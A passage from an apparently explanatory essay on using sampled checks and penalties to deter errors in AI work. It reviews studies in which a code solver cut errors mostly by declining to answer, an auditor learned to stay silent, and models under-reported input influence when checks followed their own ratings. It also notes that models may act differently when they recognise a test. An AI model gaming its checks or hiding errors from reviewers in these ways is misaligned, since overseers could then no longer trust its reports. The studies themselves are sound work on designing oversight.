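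Agarwal and colleagues call any wrong code that the solver submits a hallucination. On 200 problems outside the training set, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts. The rate barely changed in three comparison runs, ending at 60.8% when both models trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards, 59.8% when both trained with one fixed table of more detailed rewards, and 62.2% when only the solver trained. The 52% reduction in the paper's abstract compares 28.6% with 59.8%, the lowest rate among the comparison runs.

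Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. It tended to decline problems it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% overall. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver's hallucination rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for the run with right-or-wrong rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. A solver can reach a low hallucination rate without being useful. One trained alone, with a small reward for declining, hallucinated in only 1% of attempts because it declined 97.5% of the time.

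The experiment shows that penalties for detected errors can change what a model does, but it provides little evidence about sampling. The auditor saw every piece of code that the solver submitted, so the experiment did not test the effect of a 5% or 10% checking rate. The rewards also came from the benchmark's tests, which are far more reliable than most reviewers. Each method had only one training run. The controller's final estimates for the eight reward tables were nearly equal, which makes it hard to say why switching between them worked so much better than keeping one.

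The run with the fixed, detailed scoring table is perhaps the more useful result for anyone designing checks. Partway through training, its auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of the code. The table gave the auditor 1 point for catching wrong code, deducted 1 for a false alarm, and deducted nothing for leaving wrong code unchallenged.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a fix that uses random sampling, though they haven't tested it. A trusted judge reviews everything the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest, and an error found in that random share counts against both models. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and the judge, who makes no mistakes, reviews 5% of the unflagged ones. Then 62% of wrong answers reach the judge, and to deter the solver, its loss from failing a review needs to be about 1.6 times its gain from a wrong answer. If the auditor stops flagging, the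 random review still catches 5% of wrong answers, but the loss then has to be 20 times the gain.

### Telling the model about the checks

Most clients can only write instructions for the model they use, not train it. These instructions might include how often someone checks the work and the consequences of an error.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to a stated checking rule. The checks covered the models' explanations of their answers, not the answers themselves. A model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced its answer. To check a rating, the researchers changed that part of the input three times, for example by doubling a number in a maths problem, and calculated the fraction of changes that altered the answer. The model's score fell by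 the square of the difference between its rating and this fraction.

When there are too few checks to cover every part, concentrating them on the parts that the model rates as important rewards under-reporting. If a part changes the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average when someone checks it, because three trials can't come out at exactly one half. A rating of 0 would lose 0.333 on average if someone checked it, but under this rule nobody checks parts rated 0, so the model scores best by rating everything at 0.

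Zhang and colleagues fix this by reserving a minimum share of the checking budget for random checks, so that a report of all zeros also loses score. If every part has an influence of one half, an honest report loses 0.083 per check. A report of all zeros loses 0.333 per check but attracts only the random checks, so honesty scores better once the random share exceeds 25% of the budget. If every part has an influence of 0.9, a random share of 3.6% is enough.

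To test this on real questions, they computed the best-scoring reports for 4,000 cases. When checks followed the ratings, the best report set 36.9% of the ratings to zero and was truthful about the rest. Fully random checks made every rating truthful, and a 10% floor made about 98% truthful. Whether 10% is enough depends on the data, as the example with an influence of one half shows, so a client shouldn't copy that figure without thought. A bonus for each checked part that the model had rated above zero didn't help, because it made the best report claim influence for parts that had none.

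Zhang and colleagues then gave five models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, a menu of possible reports. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always chose silence if checks followed the ratings and the honest report if checks were random. When the prompt described only the checking rule, they chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, the models under-reported more when checks followed the ratings, but the researchers treat this as a sign of the direction of the effect, not as proof of a settled strategy.

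The near-perfect response to listed rewards doesn't show that the threat of a check would stop a model from taking a shortcut in ordinary work, where nobody has told it to avoid the penalty. The models were instructed to maximise their reward and, in that version, to pick the option with the highest reward shown, which a model could do by finding the largest number on a list.

The lesson about floors is more certain, because it depends on arithmetic and not on what models understand. An invoice agent trained only on checks of the records it flags will learn to flag fewer, so the training should also penalise errors found in a random sample of unflagged records.

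Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested whether adding incentive wording to the prompt improves AI work. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, the wording had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded, but changing the resources did. On the hardest group of tasks, a policy that adjusted the resources for each task raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, and it measured success, not cheating. The paper also reports a large fall in how often agents game their targets, but that result comes from a simulation in which Su specified how agents respond to incentives.

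Neither experiment varied the stated chance of a check, for example by telling some models it was 1% and others 50%, so they can't show whether real models have anything like a contractor's break-even point. There is also evidence that models may act differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour after a warning about checks may not last once the warning is gone.

A client loses little by mentioning the checks, but plain instructions about the work are probably more useful. An agent told only that "we check 5% of records" still has to work out how to handle an illegible field, while one told to "mark illegible fields as illegible" already knows.

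### Penalties for the person who answers for the work

Penalties can deter a person from submitting AI work without checking it. arXiv, for example, has introduced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI text. Suppose checking a paper's references takes two hours, and an author would give up 400 hours of work to avoid a ban. By the break-even formula, a 0.5% chance of being caught is enough to make checking worthwhile.

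The real chance of being caught may well be higher for invented references, since any reader can look one up for years afterwards. It is much lower for a real reference that doesn't support the claim, or for a subtle mistake in the analysis. The ban also does little to deter someone who doesn't plan to post another paper. A penalty that applies only to AI text gives people a reason to hide that they used AI. Penalizing invented references, whoever wrote them, would avoid this.

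Refunds such as Deloitte's work in the same way but may be too small. If not checking a report saves a firm $30,000 of staff time, and the firm would have to refund $100,000 if a reader found the errors, it saves money on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 30%. Damage to the firm's reputation would lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot. Neither the ban nor the refund shows by itself that people now check more carefully.

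Someone also has to reward the checkers. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which governments pay private auditors to examine AI companies. In this market, good auditing is expensive, and companies can tell good auditors from bad ones but the government can't. Some companies develop AI safely only when they face a good auditor.

Paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour gives them little reason to audit well. Suppose good auditing costs an auditor 1 and each catch earns 2. A company that faces a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor catches nothing and loses 1. A bad auditor spends nothing and catches nothing, so it breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing in good methods, and companies go back to taking risks.

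Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. With the same figures, a good auditor whose client behaves safely now earns 2 − 1 = 1. A bad auditor earns 2 unless someone exposes its failure, so good auditing earns more if the chance of exposure is above 50%. The government therefore needs a strong monitoring capacity of its own. In their model, encouraging auditors where the risks are low can also slow companies down for little benefit.

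These results come from a model and include no data from real auditors. Still, Agarwal and colleagues' fixed reward table went wrong in much the same way, by rewarding catches without penalizing silence. A client who pays a reviewer per error found creates a milder version of this problem, since a reviewer of good work would earn almost nothing. A flat fee with a deduction for missed seeded errors would be better.

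### Where the evidence is strongest

Training has much better support than warnings as a way to change the model itself. It makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a reward based on checks will change behaviour in some way, and Agarwal and colleagues' solver did change. The main uncertainty is whether the model learns to avoid errors in general or only those that reviewers recognise. Developers could learn a lot by training the same model with checks on 1%, 5% and 20% of its outputs, then counting the shortcuts in work it had not been told would be checked. None of these studies included this simple experiment.

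The strongest field evidence is for penalizing people, but it comes from Indonesian road builders and Danish taxpayers, who weren't supervising AI. Applying it to people who do seems fairly safe where they could have found the error with a little effort, as with an invented reference. It is less safe where even a careful person would have missed the error. A penalty then mostly discourages people from using AI for that work, or from admitting that they did.

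A client who buys access to a model usually can't retrain it, and shouldn't count on deterring it by warning that its work will be checked. But the client can correct the model by changing its instructions after an error, and can hold the supplier to a contract that states a checking rate and a penalty. Neither measure depends on how the model responds to the prospect of a check.
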